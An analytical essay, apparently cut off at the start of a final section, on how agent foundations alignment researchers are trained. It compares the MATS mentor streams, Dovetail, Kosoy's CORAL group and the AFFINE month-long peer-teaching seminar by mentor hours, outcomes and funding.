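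At three hours a week for ten weeks, a fellow spends 30 hours with Demski, 10 of them one-on-one. For a fellow who works 40 hours a week, those are 7.5% and 2.5% of their working time. If choosing a topic takes the full two weeks, 24 hours remain for working on it together, 8 of them one-on-one. A twelve-week cohort would have 36 hours in total, 12 of them one-on-one. Written messages would add some contact. Unplanned conversation probably adds little, because MATS lists Demski's location for the summer 2026 programme as Grand Rapids, Michigan, while most fellows work in Berkeley.

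Ten hours is plenty of time to pass on facts that nobody has written down. If it takes ten minutes to explain why a certain definition fails, Demski could give a fellow sixty such warnings in their meetings alone. Choosing which sixty is difficult, because the fellow doesn't know what to ask and the mentor may not realise what the fellow doesn't know. Weekly meetings help if the fellow brings real attempts, because each attempt reminds the mentor of similar failures. A fellow could also bring research ideas for Demski to rate, as Olah suggests, and get through perhaps twenty in an hour.

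Learning when to give up on a problem is harder in a programme this short. Someone who settles on a topic in week two and presents it in week ten can rely on Demski's judgement, but they will face that decision only once or twice, and won't find out for years whether they decided well.

The group meetings may be the best opportunity to learn the field's sense of what would count as an answer. They take up 20 of the 30 hours, and when outside collaborators come, fellows can watch experienced people disagree. That is about as much time as the three days of joint research in MIRI's 2016 summer programme, or 24 hours if each day lasted eight. Spreading the meetings over ten weeks is probably better, because fellows who get stuck between them can come back with better questions. But the full thirty hours is still less than one working week, while Demski's colleagues at MIRI had years of such discussions.

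### Ngo's stream and the Alignment Research Center

Other mentors in the theory track, including Richard Ngo and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), arrange their time differently. Ngo, who previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, studies intelligence that involves many agents. He thinks existing theories poorly describe how agents model each other, merge or make threats. ARC is a small nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who attended MIRI's first workshop. It looks for systematic, mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. This research is close to agent foundations, and ARC's way of hosting fellows would work just as well for research on agents.

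The hours below assume a ten-week programme and a 40-hour week, and come from the terms MATS published for its theory track in 2026.

| Stream | Time with the mentor | Over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Demski | 1 hour alone and 2 hours in a group each week | 10 hours alone, 20 in a group |
| Ngo | About 2 days a week in person, with Ngo broadly available | About 20 days, shared among the fellows |
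| ARC | At least 1 hour a week, and often 2 to 3 | 10 to 30 hours, plus about 100 with other researchers |

Ngo's days in person should make small questions easier to ask. A fellow can ask about a doubtful step when they reach it, instead of saving it for a meeting several days later and perhaps deciding it isn't worth mentioning. Fellows can also overhear what Ngo tells the others. This depends on his turning up, and MATS's *Richard Ngo* lists a more ordinary arrangement of one to two hours of individual meetings a week. That would give a fellow 10 to 20 hours with him, about the same as in Demski's stream.

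Ngo gives fellows a lot of freedom, asking only that they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting, though he warns that his advice will be better on subjects close to his own. One fellow treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game whose interests partly conflict. Another used evolutionary models to describe circuits in neural networks. A third took results on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other and extended them to probabilistic reasoning. Ngo requires no specific qualifications and likes applicants who have written good blog posts or have something interesting to say about his work. In another version of MATS's *Richard Ngo*, he seeks help with a theory of agents as coalitions, and his main criterion is clarity of reasoning.

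ARC comes closest to the working conditions MIRI's staff had. Fellows work in its Berkeley offices, and a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. That is about ten hours a week, or 100 hours over ten weeks, more than three times Demski's total. Most fellows work on several projects, and some have several mentors, so they can see that good researchers disagree and don't have to treat one person's preferences as the standard. Fellows have less say over the subject, since they and their mentors choose projects that fit ARC's research goals.

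In a London stream on heuristic arguments, which are ways of estimating mathematical quantities without a full proof, fellows practise choosing research problems. According to MATS, the mentor discusses a few problems with each fellow, gives them time to work on each, and expects them to be working almost entirely on one by the third week. Two weeks isn't long to judge a theoretical problem, but trying several teaches fellows something about choosing that they wouldn't learn from being assigned one.

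### Kosoy, Wentworth and the field's share of the programme

MATS has had agent foundations mentors since its early cohorts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, ran a stream in 2022. He studies natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to form the same concepts when they look at the same world. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, returned as a mentor in the winter of 2023–24 and gave one of that cohort's twelve seminars. Kosoy now recruits through another summer fellowship and may offer exceptional fellows a further paid position afterwards.

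In August 2022, according to LessWrong's *MATS Program*, some early fellows posted a proposal to test the definition of an agent in Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of infra-Bayesianism for agents that are part of the physical world. Testing someone else's definition is good practice for newcomers because they first have to decide what it should get right.

At least one person from the first four cohorts went on to work with MIRI's agent foundations team. In a survey that MATS carried out in early and mid 2024, this person described the work as "prosaic agent foundations". The team left MIRI that June, so the job cannot have lasted long in that form. Another respondent thought that without MATS they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations later, so the programme can evidently also lead people away from the field.

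In the winter of 2023–24, Kosoy was one of 23 mentors, and 52% of the final presentations were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures by track for summer 2026. Of the 2,203 applicants, 687 chose the theory track, as did 36 (29%) of the 126 who received offers. That percentage greatly overstates the share of agent foundations. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 may have gone to streams outside theory. The track also includes theories of interpretability and work on the moral status of AI systems.

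By a rough estimate, MATS trains only a few people a year in agent foundations. A cohort has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, an average of 1.2 fellows per mentor. MATS lists Demski and Ngo under agent foundations, and at that average they would have two or three fellows between them, about 2% of the cohort. If each took four, their eight fellows would make up about 7%.

MATS selects its mentors, so student demand isn't the only limit on a field's place in the programme. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have about 80 places. It chooses mentors based on what a range of experts think of each research direction. That winter, it deliberately reduced the share of interpretability and increased that of evaluations, oversight and control. A field that outsiders find hard to judge is at a disadvantage in this process, even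 if many good students want to join it.

### What fellows and mentors reported

Fellows like the programme and value the mentorship. In the winter of 2023–24 they rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme. The median fellow estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Fellows also rated their own improvement on a scale of 10, and the average gain was 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for depth of technical skill and 1.35 for research taste. They aren't well placed to measure their own taste, but the order is unsurprising, because people can learn what a field contains faster than they can learn to tell which work in it is good.

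Peers matter about as much as mentors. Among 72 alumni of the first four cohorts who answered the 2024 survey, 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or added a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. The least valuable mentors generally had very little time or had mentored less before. One respondent most valued quickly absorbing how experienced researchers see the world, and another described learning about the field by "osmosis" from seminars, peers and parties. These are the survey's best descriptions of people picking up unwritten knowledge, but neither respondent said what they could do afterwards that they couldn't do before. The 72 respondents were only 46% of the alumni, and those who had done well may have been more willing to answer.

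68% of survey respondents had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. Of those asked about their publications, 78% thought the work possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. That is plausible, since the programme gave them an office, an income and a deadline, but their answers don't show how much was due to the mentor's teaching rather than this support.

Mentors were also optimistic in the winter of 2023–24, judging that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41% could receive a job offer from an AI company's safety team. MATS followed some of these fellows through a four-month extension and checked on them again about five months after it ended. About 75% of extension fellows had published in some form, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading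 AI company and done so. Of the 18 who answered, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a doctorate, and three had no job. This suggests that mentors' opinions in the last week don't reliably predict what fellows do next, though the numbers are small and jobs depend on vacancies as well as ability.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common single answer in MATS's published results was greater research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered most, which is reasonable if one adds the last three answers together, although the same person may have given all three. A stronger résumé may matter less in agent foundations, because the field has few employers.

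### Choosing people who already have taste

Some of the judgement fellows show at the end of the programme was already there when they applied. For the summer 2026 cohort, many empirical streams gave applicants a test of research taste, in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. Among the 393 people who took it, mentors ranked 47% of those with the top grade as candidates for a place, compared with 12% of those with the bottom grade. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had about a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen applicant they didn't rank. Chance alone would give 50%, so the test predicts mentors' rankings only weakly.

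MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on the test. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top grade's average of 64.4. Either AI systems can already produce what the examiners accept as good taste, or the test measures something easier. Either would be a problem for certifying taste with a written exercise. The test also wasn't for theorists, and someone can agree with a mentor's ranking and still be wrong about which research will succeed.

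Mentors' later ratings don't isolate taste either. Mentors score fellows on several qualities, but MATS (2026) found that a single factor, something like overall quality, accounts for 60–70% of the variation. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to score everything highly. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four consecutive cohorts. In the three cohorts for which MATS reports it, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Mentors are therefore partly guessing when they choose fellows, so selection explains less of the programme's record than it first seems to. The unexplained variation may also reflect noise in the ratings.

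### Whether the format favours tractable problems

MATS is short and expects a finished product, which gives fellows a reason to choose problems that will yield something in time, especially if they want an extension or a job. Theory fellows are expected to finish with a paper, a technical report, a formal result or a conceptual write-up. In Demski's stream, fellows who agree on a topic at the end of week two have about three weeks before their research plan is due. Altair, by comparison, hoped for something like a first paper after three years of independent work.

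MATS participants describe some of this pressure. One early alumnus complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Fellows in the 2024 extension said that after ten weeks they had only just built up momentum and were far from having publishable results. MATS concluded that it should keep encouraging publications and legible output, and that many fellows would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines. That advice suits someone running experiments on language models better than someone trying to find out whether their definition of trust makes sense.

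MATS accepts part of the criticism. It says that theory usually takes longer than experiments, expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme, and lets them submit a conceptual write-up where others might submit a paper. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, went further in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), which explains a $25,000 donation to a fellowship for more exploratory research. He considered MATS far from the ideal place to train "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months, but the programme lasted ten weeks. It also chose people to suit established mentors rather than for their own ideas, and its milestones mostly built scientific and engineering skills. He argued that other programmes should fill the gap. MATS has since lengthened its extension from 4 months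 to between 6 and 12, and the Residency covers the period Kidd thought ideal, though it is for people with more experience.

There is also a case for the pressure. Nora Ammann, who co-founded the fellowship that Kidd was funding, replied that many theoretical projects had seemed compelling to her but produced nothing, because the researchers were never forced to turn abstract ideas into something they could test. A deadline alone doesn't force this, since a fellow can write up an untestable idea in ten weeks. But having to explain the idea to empirical researchers at a symposium might at least reveal that nobody can say what it predicts. Another commenter doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on quick feedback from existing systems. That is a fair warning against demanding experiments too early, although these examples, like Altair's example of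 Turing, are all theorists who succeeded.

The fellows' projects differ in how well they suit a deadline. Extending a known result on cooperation to probabilities probably suits one well, because the fellow starts with a theorem and a clear idea of what a stronger one would look like. Treating a person's successive selves as players in a game is much more open, so the format doesn't prevent fellows from choosing vague questions, at least with a mentor like Ngo who encourages them. The format probably does discourage them from spending two months on a definition and then discarding it, which is ordinary work in agent foundations but looks like failure on a poster.

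MATS could measure this effect by recording the questions theory fellows wanted to answer when they arrived and the ones they had answered by the end. Researchers outside the programme could then rate the importance of each question without knowing which list it came from. If the later questions were consistently less important, the deadline might be the cause, or the fellows might have learned how hard their original questions were. Comparing fellows who knew from the start that they had a year with those who had only ten weeks would help distinguish these explanations.

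## Small research groups with longer apprenticeships

At two small research groups, a newcomer who does well can keep working with the same people, whereas MATS fellows who extend their stay usually see less of their mentors. Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, keeps some fellows for up to a year. Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), may offer paid work to the best people she mentors on a summer fellowship.

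### Dovetail's first cohort

Altair advertised a fellowship in September 2024, received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow had already worked with him on a project at AI Safety Camp. Altair (2025) says in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that he rejected some people because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for him to help. According to Dovetail's *Contributors*, the four fellows were two undergraduates, a master's student and a physicist with a doctorate.

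Altair paid the fellows $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant. By mid-February 2025 he had paid them about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research. A website, illustrations, copy-editing and recorded talks cost another $3,840. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he planned, so he still had more than half of the grant, and he extended the fellowship by four months.

In the first three months the fellows wrote four posts explaining other people's research, two posts with small original results, and two opinion posts containing ideas they had not yet formalized. They wrote no papers, because Altair didn't think they had any results yet. He suspected that someone more skilled at writing papers could have turned the material into some, but he thought these would mostly have wasted readers' time.

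Altair concluded that newcomers take about three months to get up to speed. He had seen the same thing at AI Safety Camp, with a mostly different group. He also concluded that three months is rarely enough to make progress in agent foundations worth telling anyone about. Similar programmes do produce papers in that time, but he thinks most of those projects involve experiments. A fellow can train a small model, test a hypothesis and report what happened, even if it was a surprise. Other projects are led by someone like a professor, who already runs a lab and can hand out small pieces of a larger research programme. Altair partly blames himself, since he can think of researchers who have produced comparable results in three months.

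The three months seem less daunting given that his fellows worked about half-time, averaging some 240 hours each, or six weeks of full-time work. Dovetail'scall for its next cohort told applicants that people need roughly six weeks to learn enough to see how the field's concepts relate to its problems, which matches the first estimate if it assumes full-time work. Even so, a full-time fellow on a ten-week programme would have only four weeks left for research. Both figures are one mentor's impression of a few people, and some ideas may take months to absorb however many hours a week someone studies.

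### Why Altair assigns explainers

Altair thinks most research is badly explained, so explainers are useful to other readers. Writing them also helps newcomers learn. Newcomers have to read unfamiliar papers anyway, and trying to explain a paper shows them which parts they don't understand. They can then decide whether to study those parts further. They also get practice at writing before they have results of their own.

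People usually summarize the Good Regulator Theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Dovetail's *Our Writings*, it is debatable whether the paper proves this. A student can repeat the summary without noticing the problem, but to explain the proof they have to work out what "model" means in it. Dovetail's researchers wrote an explainer on the theorem and also proved a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. The result is small, but it answers the sort of question that occurs to people who have checked what the original theorem assumes.

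An explainer is weaker evidence of research taste. It shows that the writer understands a result somebody else thought worth proving, and perhaps the reasons for its definitions, but not that they can choose a good problem. It is also an imperfect test of understanding. Altair learned from the fellowship that writing skill has little to do with research skill, so a confusing explainer may come from someone who understands the theorem perfectly well. A mentor would have to question them to find out.

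Writing explainers also takes time that fellows could spend on new results. Altair has so far thought the explainers worth that time, but he is open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results, not just more papers.

### A mentor who is still learning

Altair acknowledges that he had not produced a result in three years of research, and that he could not keep up with the technical side of four fellows' projects, even when he had assigned them. But he had won funding, conference organisers kept inviting him, and he could hold his own in technical conversations. Nearly all the anonymous feedback on his groups was positive. He discounts much of this evidence because he has seen other people repeatedly attract money and followers and, in his opinion, use both poorly. He thinks a lot of his value comes from being in his mid-thirties, having worked at several companies, and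 having been around people worried about AI since about 2010.

A mentor in this position has no record of choosing problems well, but he can give fellows questions, reading and a group to work in. This mentor had been a MIRI fellow and had taken part in MATS, so he could pass on some of what he learned there. He may explain the basics better than an expert would, since he learned them more recently and may remember what confused him.

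The fellows did much of their learning without Altair. They arranged their own meetings to read papers and textbooks together, and their chat server, which included some outside researchers, became so busy that he stopped following every conversation. He regretted not doing more to encourage this. He had let everyone choose the project that interested them most, so the four worked on different things and had less reason to collaborate. He thought some would have been equally happy with a shared topic, and wished he had asked them to present their projects to each other a few weeks in. Working together matters more when the mentor is inexperienced, because the fellows need somebody else who can find the mistakes in a proof.

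Altair has also tried to write down the group's frame, meaning the concepts in which it states its problems. *About this wiki* explains that the field is too unsettled, and draws on too many disciplines, for a clear outline from beginning to end, so he wrote a set of linked pages that can be read in any order. Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, for instance, gives one reason for the work: the arguments that AI could destroy humanity are still informal. Dovetail thinks they give little precise guidance on what to do and hopes to formalize them. A new fellow can read this before the first meeting and spend the meeting discussing their disagreements with it. Altair was not satisfied with the wiki and thought it should be about twice as long and better explained.

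### From the first cohort to the second

By September 2025 Dovetail had a second leader, Alfred Harwood, and money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. It offered ten-week fellowships at a rate of £36,000 a year, which it regarded as long work trials, with extensions to a full year for some fellows. Applicants had three interviews and, before the last one, spent six to ten hours developing a proposal, for which Dovetail paid them £200. This let the leaders see how applicants approached an open question before admitting them.

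Fellows met two to five times a week because Dovetail had found that explaining what a research problem involves can take a long time. They had to produce a write-up at the end of the ten weeks, although Dovetail warned them that results usually take longer.

Harwood's progress is the best evidence that Dovetail's approach can work. He was the physicist in the first cohort, and had become interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. Less than two years later, he was helping to choose fellows and suggest problems to them. He also helped write *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, which Dovetail published in early 2026. Its theorem quantifies how much an observer learns about an unknown world from seeing which course of action is best in it.

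Suppose the world has n states and the agent can take any of m actions in each. A policy is a choice of one action for every state, so there are m^n policies. In almost every possible world exactly one policy is best, and each is best in an equal share of the worlds. An observer who starts out knowing nothing and then learns the best policy can rule out all but one of these shares, gaining n log m bits of information, or 20 bits with ten states and four actions. Harwood points out in an informal explainer of the paper that describing the world completely would take infinitely many bits, so the agent's behaviour reveals only part of it.

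Harwood already had research experience in a related subject, from a doctorate on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. A good part of his progress is probably due to Dovetail selecting someone with that background. But he learned Dovetail's research questions after he joined, and he can now teach them to others.

### Cifuentes's extension of a theorem

Santiago Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025, gave a talk on his results at the end of January and finished a paper on 4 February. He started from a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals nearly as well as possible, an observer can work out how the agent's world behaves from its choices alone.

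Suppose an action moves the agent to a certain place 35% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this asks the agent to choose between two goals for its next 20 attempts, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it chose. If k is 6, the chance of more than 6 successes is 58%, so a perfect agent chooses that goal. If k is 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 60%, so it switches to the other goal. The observer can conclude that the action succeeds about 6 or 7 times in 20. More attempts give a closer estimate, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

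The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at.

Cifuentes proves that even if the agent acts at random, the observer can find approximately where it switches, as long as the agent always has more than half the best possible chance of success. Below that the method fails, because the agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin. In the example above, an agent that always reaches at least 80% of the best possible chance could switch a little early or late, and the observer's estimate would be between 25% and 35%.

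Surprisingly, the theorem also holds when the agent can't see where it is, but Cifuentes explains why this is less impressive than it sounds. The goals concern the agent's actual location and there is no time limit, so the agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random. It needs to know only which of the two goals is more likely to come true, and it may succeed without ever knowing that it has. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about its world. Cifuentes leaves open what an observer could learn in that case.

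For agents that don't act at random, he also replaces the original goals with simpler ones. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, and varies the lengths of the two runs. The original proof needed goals that combined a huge number of possible sequences, and its error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how many steps the goals involve. With the simpler goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. Ignoring constants, the error at n = 10,000 is about 0.1% instead of 1%.

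Cifuentes showed that an agent cannot avoid learning about its world by acting at random, and that the result also holds for a less capable agent. He showed that the agent contains this information somewhere, but not that it contains anything organised like a map.

He needed only about three months, which seems to contradict Altair's experience, but he had a precise theorem to start from and a proof to modify. Dovetail had also suggested adapting this theorem as a project, ideally to a more plausible set of goals. The goals in his version are simpler, though a long run of identical successes is still an odd thing for an agent to want. His discussion of the agent that can't see shows the most judgement in the paper. He noticed that his result depended on a strange choice of goals, and posed this as a question for someone else to answer.

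Goyal and Yadav also extend the 2025 theorem, according to the abstract of *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They too study agents that see only part of their world, but assume that the world can restart. They recover a model of what the agent will observe, which is closer to the question Cifuentes left open. So people can apparently take up a problem this clearly stated from the published paper, without a fellowship.

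Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate in the cohort, was writing an explainer on computational mechanics rather than working on a theorem. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* includes Cymbalista's introduction to the subject. Dovetail recruited again for summer 2026, and *Research Fellowship (2026)* restricts that round to UK residents. In April, a bulletin from Oxford's Mathematical Institute (2026) invited strong mathematicians to apply even if they had no experience in AI safety. Altair had rejected some of his first applicants because they plainly weren't interested in agent foundations. The wider search should bring in better mathematicians, but they will probably need more of the ten weeks to learn what motivates the field's questions.

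### Kosoy's route into the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy asks for much more mathematics at the start. Her learning-theoretic agenda builds on learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation a learner needs to do well. She wants to prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes work on how learners exploit patterns built from simpler ones, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about each other. Part of the work uses infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and chooses the action with the best worst case across the set.

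In February 2025 Kosoy planned a three-month programme for two to four people, described in *Gauging interest for a learning-theoretic agenda mentorship programme* (Kosoy, 2025). She expected a typical applicant to be a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. Applicants did not need these credentials, but they had to have proved original theorems and would take a mathematics test. She would do most of the mentoring herself, with weekly calls and two weeks together in person. She cancelled the programme for lack of money.

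Kosoy then recruited, with the same mathematical requirements, through the summer 2026 fellowship of Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). Any paid work at CORAL afterwards would depend on its funds. One participant in her 2022 stream at MATS, a similar programme, had later taken a long-term position on the agenda.

People who don't yet have the background can prepare. Kosoy published a reading list in 2023 and video lectures in 2024. In spring 2025 Gergely and Kōshin offered a six-week online course in the classical learning theory that comes before infra-Bayesianism. Gergely, who taught it, has a doctorate in mathematics and had worked with Kosoy for two years. Each week had an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and about two hours of problems. The organisers built the course around problem sets because, in their experience, people learned to use the material by solving problems.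 Applicants had to submit solutions to one fairly easy question and one hard one. The course cost $200, refunded in full to anyone who attended every week and finished.

Kosoy's fellows choose from a list of projects she provides. They typically take an idea she has only sketched in the agenda and write a more detailed or rigorous account of it, perhaps proving some basic results. This is also an explainer, but harder to write than most of Dovetail's, because the fellow may have to supply missing mathematics. Fellows get less practice at deciding what to work on, since Kosoy has already chosen the options.

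### Whether a mathematical agenda travels more easily

In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the value of theoretical research*, Petillo observes that anyone can discuss philosophical questions about goals or understanding, but the questions are too imprecise for anyone to settle. Few people can contribute to Kosoy's agenda, but those who can are able to check each other's work without sharing her philosophy.

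Experts outside the field can also check Kosoy's work. Kosoy published a long article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and a paper at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites both. Referees can tell whether a theorem about learning is correct and whether it would interest other learning theorists. Their review gives Kosoy some of the outside correction that MIRI lacked during its years of secrecy, though it doesn't establish that a theorem will help anyone align an AI system.

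Good explanations help even with an agenda this formal. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites two explainers that Brittany Gelb wrote in 2025, as well as the original 2020 posts. In another paper, Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, presents a theory called condensation. Harwood found the paper difficult and wrote his own explanation, with comments from Cifuentes on the draft. Eisenstat's ideas are therefore reaching people who entered the field after MIRI stopped training newcomers.

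The learning-theoretic agenda has attracted few full-time researchers. In 2022, Kosoy was already advertising for a mathematician and for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. When she later asked for money to hire a third researcher, CORAL still consisted of herself and Alex Appel. Most people don't meet the entry requirements, many who do have other career options, and funding is short. The team's small size therefore doesn't show that the ideas are hard to teach.

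Dovetail's agenda is harder to pass on in writing than Kosoy's. Dovetail describes nearly all its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that a fellow first has to find a suitable way to formalize them. Kosoy's fellows can usually start from a formalism she has already chosen and learn to use it from her lectures and problem sets. But whether she chose the right formalism is a philosophical question, and on that question they depend on her about as much as Dovetail's fellows depend on Altair.

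### If the leader stops

CORAL would struggle if Kosoy left. In her funding application to hire a third researcher, she listed three ways the project could fail: she might not find anyone suitable, the person might not be skilled enough, or the chosen research direction might not work. She did not mention that the group might lose her. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, some of it granted to Kosoy personally, and the application raised no money. Appel, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, could continue part of the work. Students would still have the papers, lectures and reading list, but nobody could tell them which of the many open problems Kosoy would try first, and why.

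Dovetail depends less on one person. Altair gave the group its own name because he wanted a research agenda to define it, not a particular set of people, and Harwood could probably run it without him. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Harwood, not Altair, as the contact for its Dovetail grant. But the same page also lists Kosoy's agenda, among 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. MIRI's team closed after its two sponsors lost hope in the work, and if ARIA changed its mind, both groups could run short of money at once.

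## The AFFINE seminar, where participants teach one another

Dovetail and CORAL can take only as many newcomers as their leaders have time for. In spring 2026 the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) tried a method that needs less of an expert's time. It brought thirty people to Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech countryside, for a month and had them do much of the teaching themselves. The organisers wanted participants to get better at finding frames, or concepts in which to state a problem, and didn't expect new results.

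### From a funding vehicle to a seminar

After MIRI closed its agent foundations team, AFFINE began as a way to apply for grants on behalf of several former members. It did not raise much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other donors, lists nothing for AFFINE in its 2024 round, $244,000 in 2025 and $203,000 in 2026. The fund lists more for Sam Eisenstat's own research programme, with $593,000 in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026. MIRI is the receiving charity for half of the 2025 grant to that programme and all of the 2026 one, so it still handles money for at least one researcher from the team it closed.

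Mateusz Bagiński, who had studied cognitive science and worked with Benson-Tilsen on a fellowship in 2024, led the work on the seminar and planned it with an independent organiser known as plex. plex counts AFFINE's website among his projects, and the seminar's contact address is at the same site. So AFFINE kept its name and website but took up a different activity. After the seminar, its core team was Bagiński and two people from Orthogonal, another small alignment group. AFFINE's older purpose may have continued alongside the seminar, since the fund labels its 2026 grants as support for technical research.

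AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) sets out several funding levels and estimates how much of the project's full value each would achieve.

| Funding | What it would pay for | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Bagiński's preparation while large funders decided | 6% |
| $130,000 | Less than the seminar needed | 9% |
| $179,520 | The month-long seminar | 44% |
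| About $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship for the next 11 months | 70% |
| $1,616,120 | The seminar and a full fellowship for about ten people | 100% |

A private funder covered the seminar in February 2026. The budgeted cost was about $6,000 for each of the thirty participants, less than MATS will pay a fellow for one month in 2027, not counting housing and meals. Benson-Tilsen had recommended funding at least the minimal fellowship, because he thinks people need several years to learn how to approach alignment and, without support afterwards, might waste much of what they gained in a month. About a month after the seminar, the fellowship was still only a plan. AFFINE then raised $10,000 to prepare for a second seminar, scheduled for January 2027.

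### How the month worked

The organisers gave participants a list of topics that might matter for aligning an AI much more capable than people. A participant picked a topic, read about it, discussed it with others, and then tried to teach it, usually to one person at a time. An app collected reading material and let people mark the topics they were willing to explain. For instance, someone who wanted to understand geometric rationality (Scott Garrabrant's work on using geometric averages instead of ordinary ones) could look for a volunteer in the app and arrange to meet the next day.

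An early plan put participants into fixed groups of three to five from the second week. Linda Linsefors, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, thought this was a mistake. Fixed groups suit people doing a project together, but plex wanted anyone who had learned a topic to move on and teach it to someone new.

According to AFFINE, four days a week had planned talks and workshops, and on two others participants proposed their own sessions. Much of the discussion happened at whiteboards in the common rooms. People elsewhere could join an online version, which offered talks and discussions but no mentored projects. The organisers suggested spending five to ten hours a week on it.

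About halfway through the month, the organisers held a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because they thought participants were putting far too much effort into legible output, work that an outsider can recognise and judge. According to AFFINE's retrospective, participants didn't believe the promise that nobody would judge them on output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually found it simplest to say what they wanted, which was ambitious theoretical work on questions too large to make much progress on in a month.

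The participants had good reason to suspect that they were being judged. In AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the organisers told applicants that, if money allowed, they would choose about ten people for the year-long fellowship, partly according to how well they collaborated. The organisers could therefore be judging everyone who wanted a fellowship place, even if they ignored papers.

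Benson-Tilsen had warned that presentations could create the same pressure. He suggested giving full credit to someone who presents a basic question, describes how they kept returning to it without reaching a publishable result, and explains why the obvious answers don't satisfy them. Such a talk would probably show more about a newcomer's taste than a short paper.

### Whether good mentors are too scarce

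One of AFFINE's two arguments against relying on mentors is that there are too few good ones. Demski, Ngo and Kosoy all helped at the seminar and also mentor elsewhere, which supports this. But AFFINE still used a lot of mentors. It credits 19, or one for every 1.6 participants, while MATS planned one for every 1.2 fellows in its summer 2026 cohort. The programmes differ in how much time each mentor gave. AFFINE planned to have two on site full-time, while others came for part of the month or took part remotely.

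Peer teaching can save a mentor time. Suppose a mentor spends an hour explaining an idea to one participant. If each participant who has heard it then spends every following hour explaining it to someone new, all thirty participants will have heard it by the end of the sixth hour, and the mentor will have spent one hour instead of thirty. A lecture would also take an hour, but thirty people couldn't all interrupt it with their own questions.

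Mistakes can build up when participants teach one another. If each explanation lost a tenth of what mattered, only about 53% would remain after six explanations. Participants can correct a misremembered theorem by checking the proof in the paper, but they have nothing to check when the idea is a mentor's sense of which definitions are likely to fail.

The scarcity of mentors is a good reason to have participants teach each other published results. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the seminar's mentors, often gets the impression that MATS graduates haven't even heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. That case is in writing, and a newcomer who has studied it for a week could explain it to another. Having experts explain it would take up hours they could use to discuss a participant's own ideas.

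### Whether peers encourage independence

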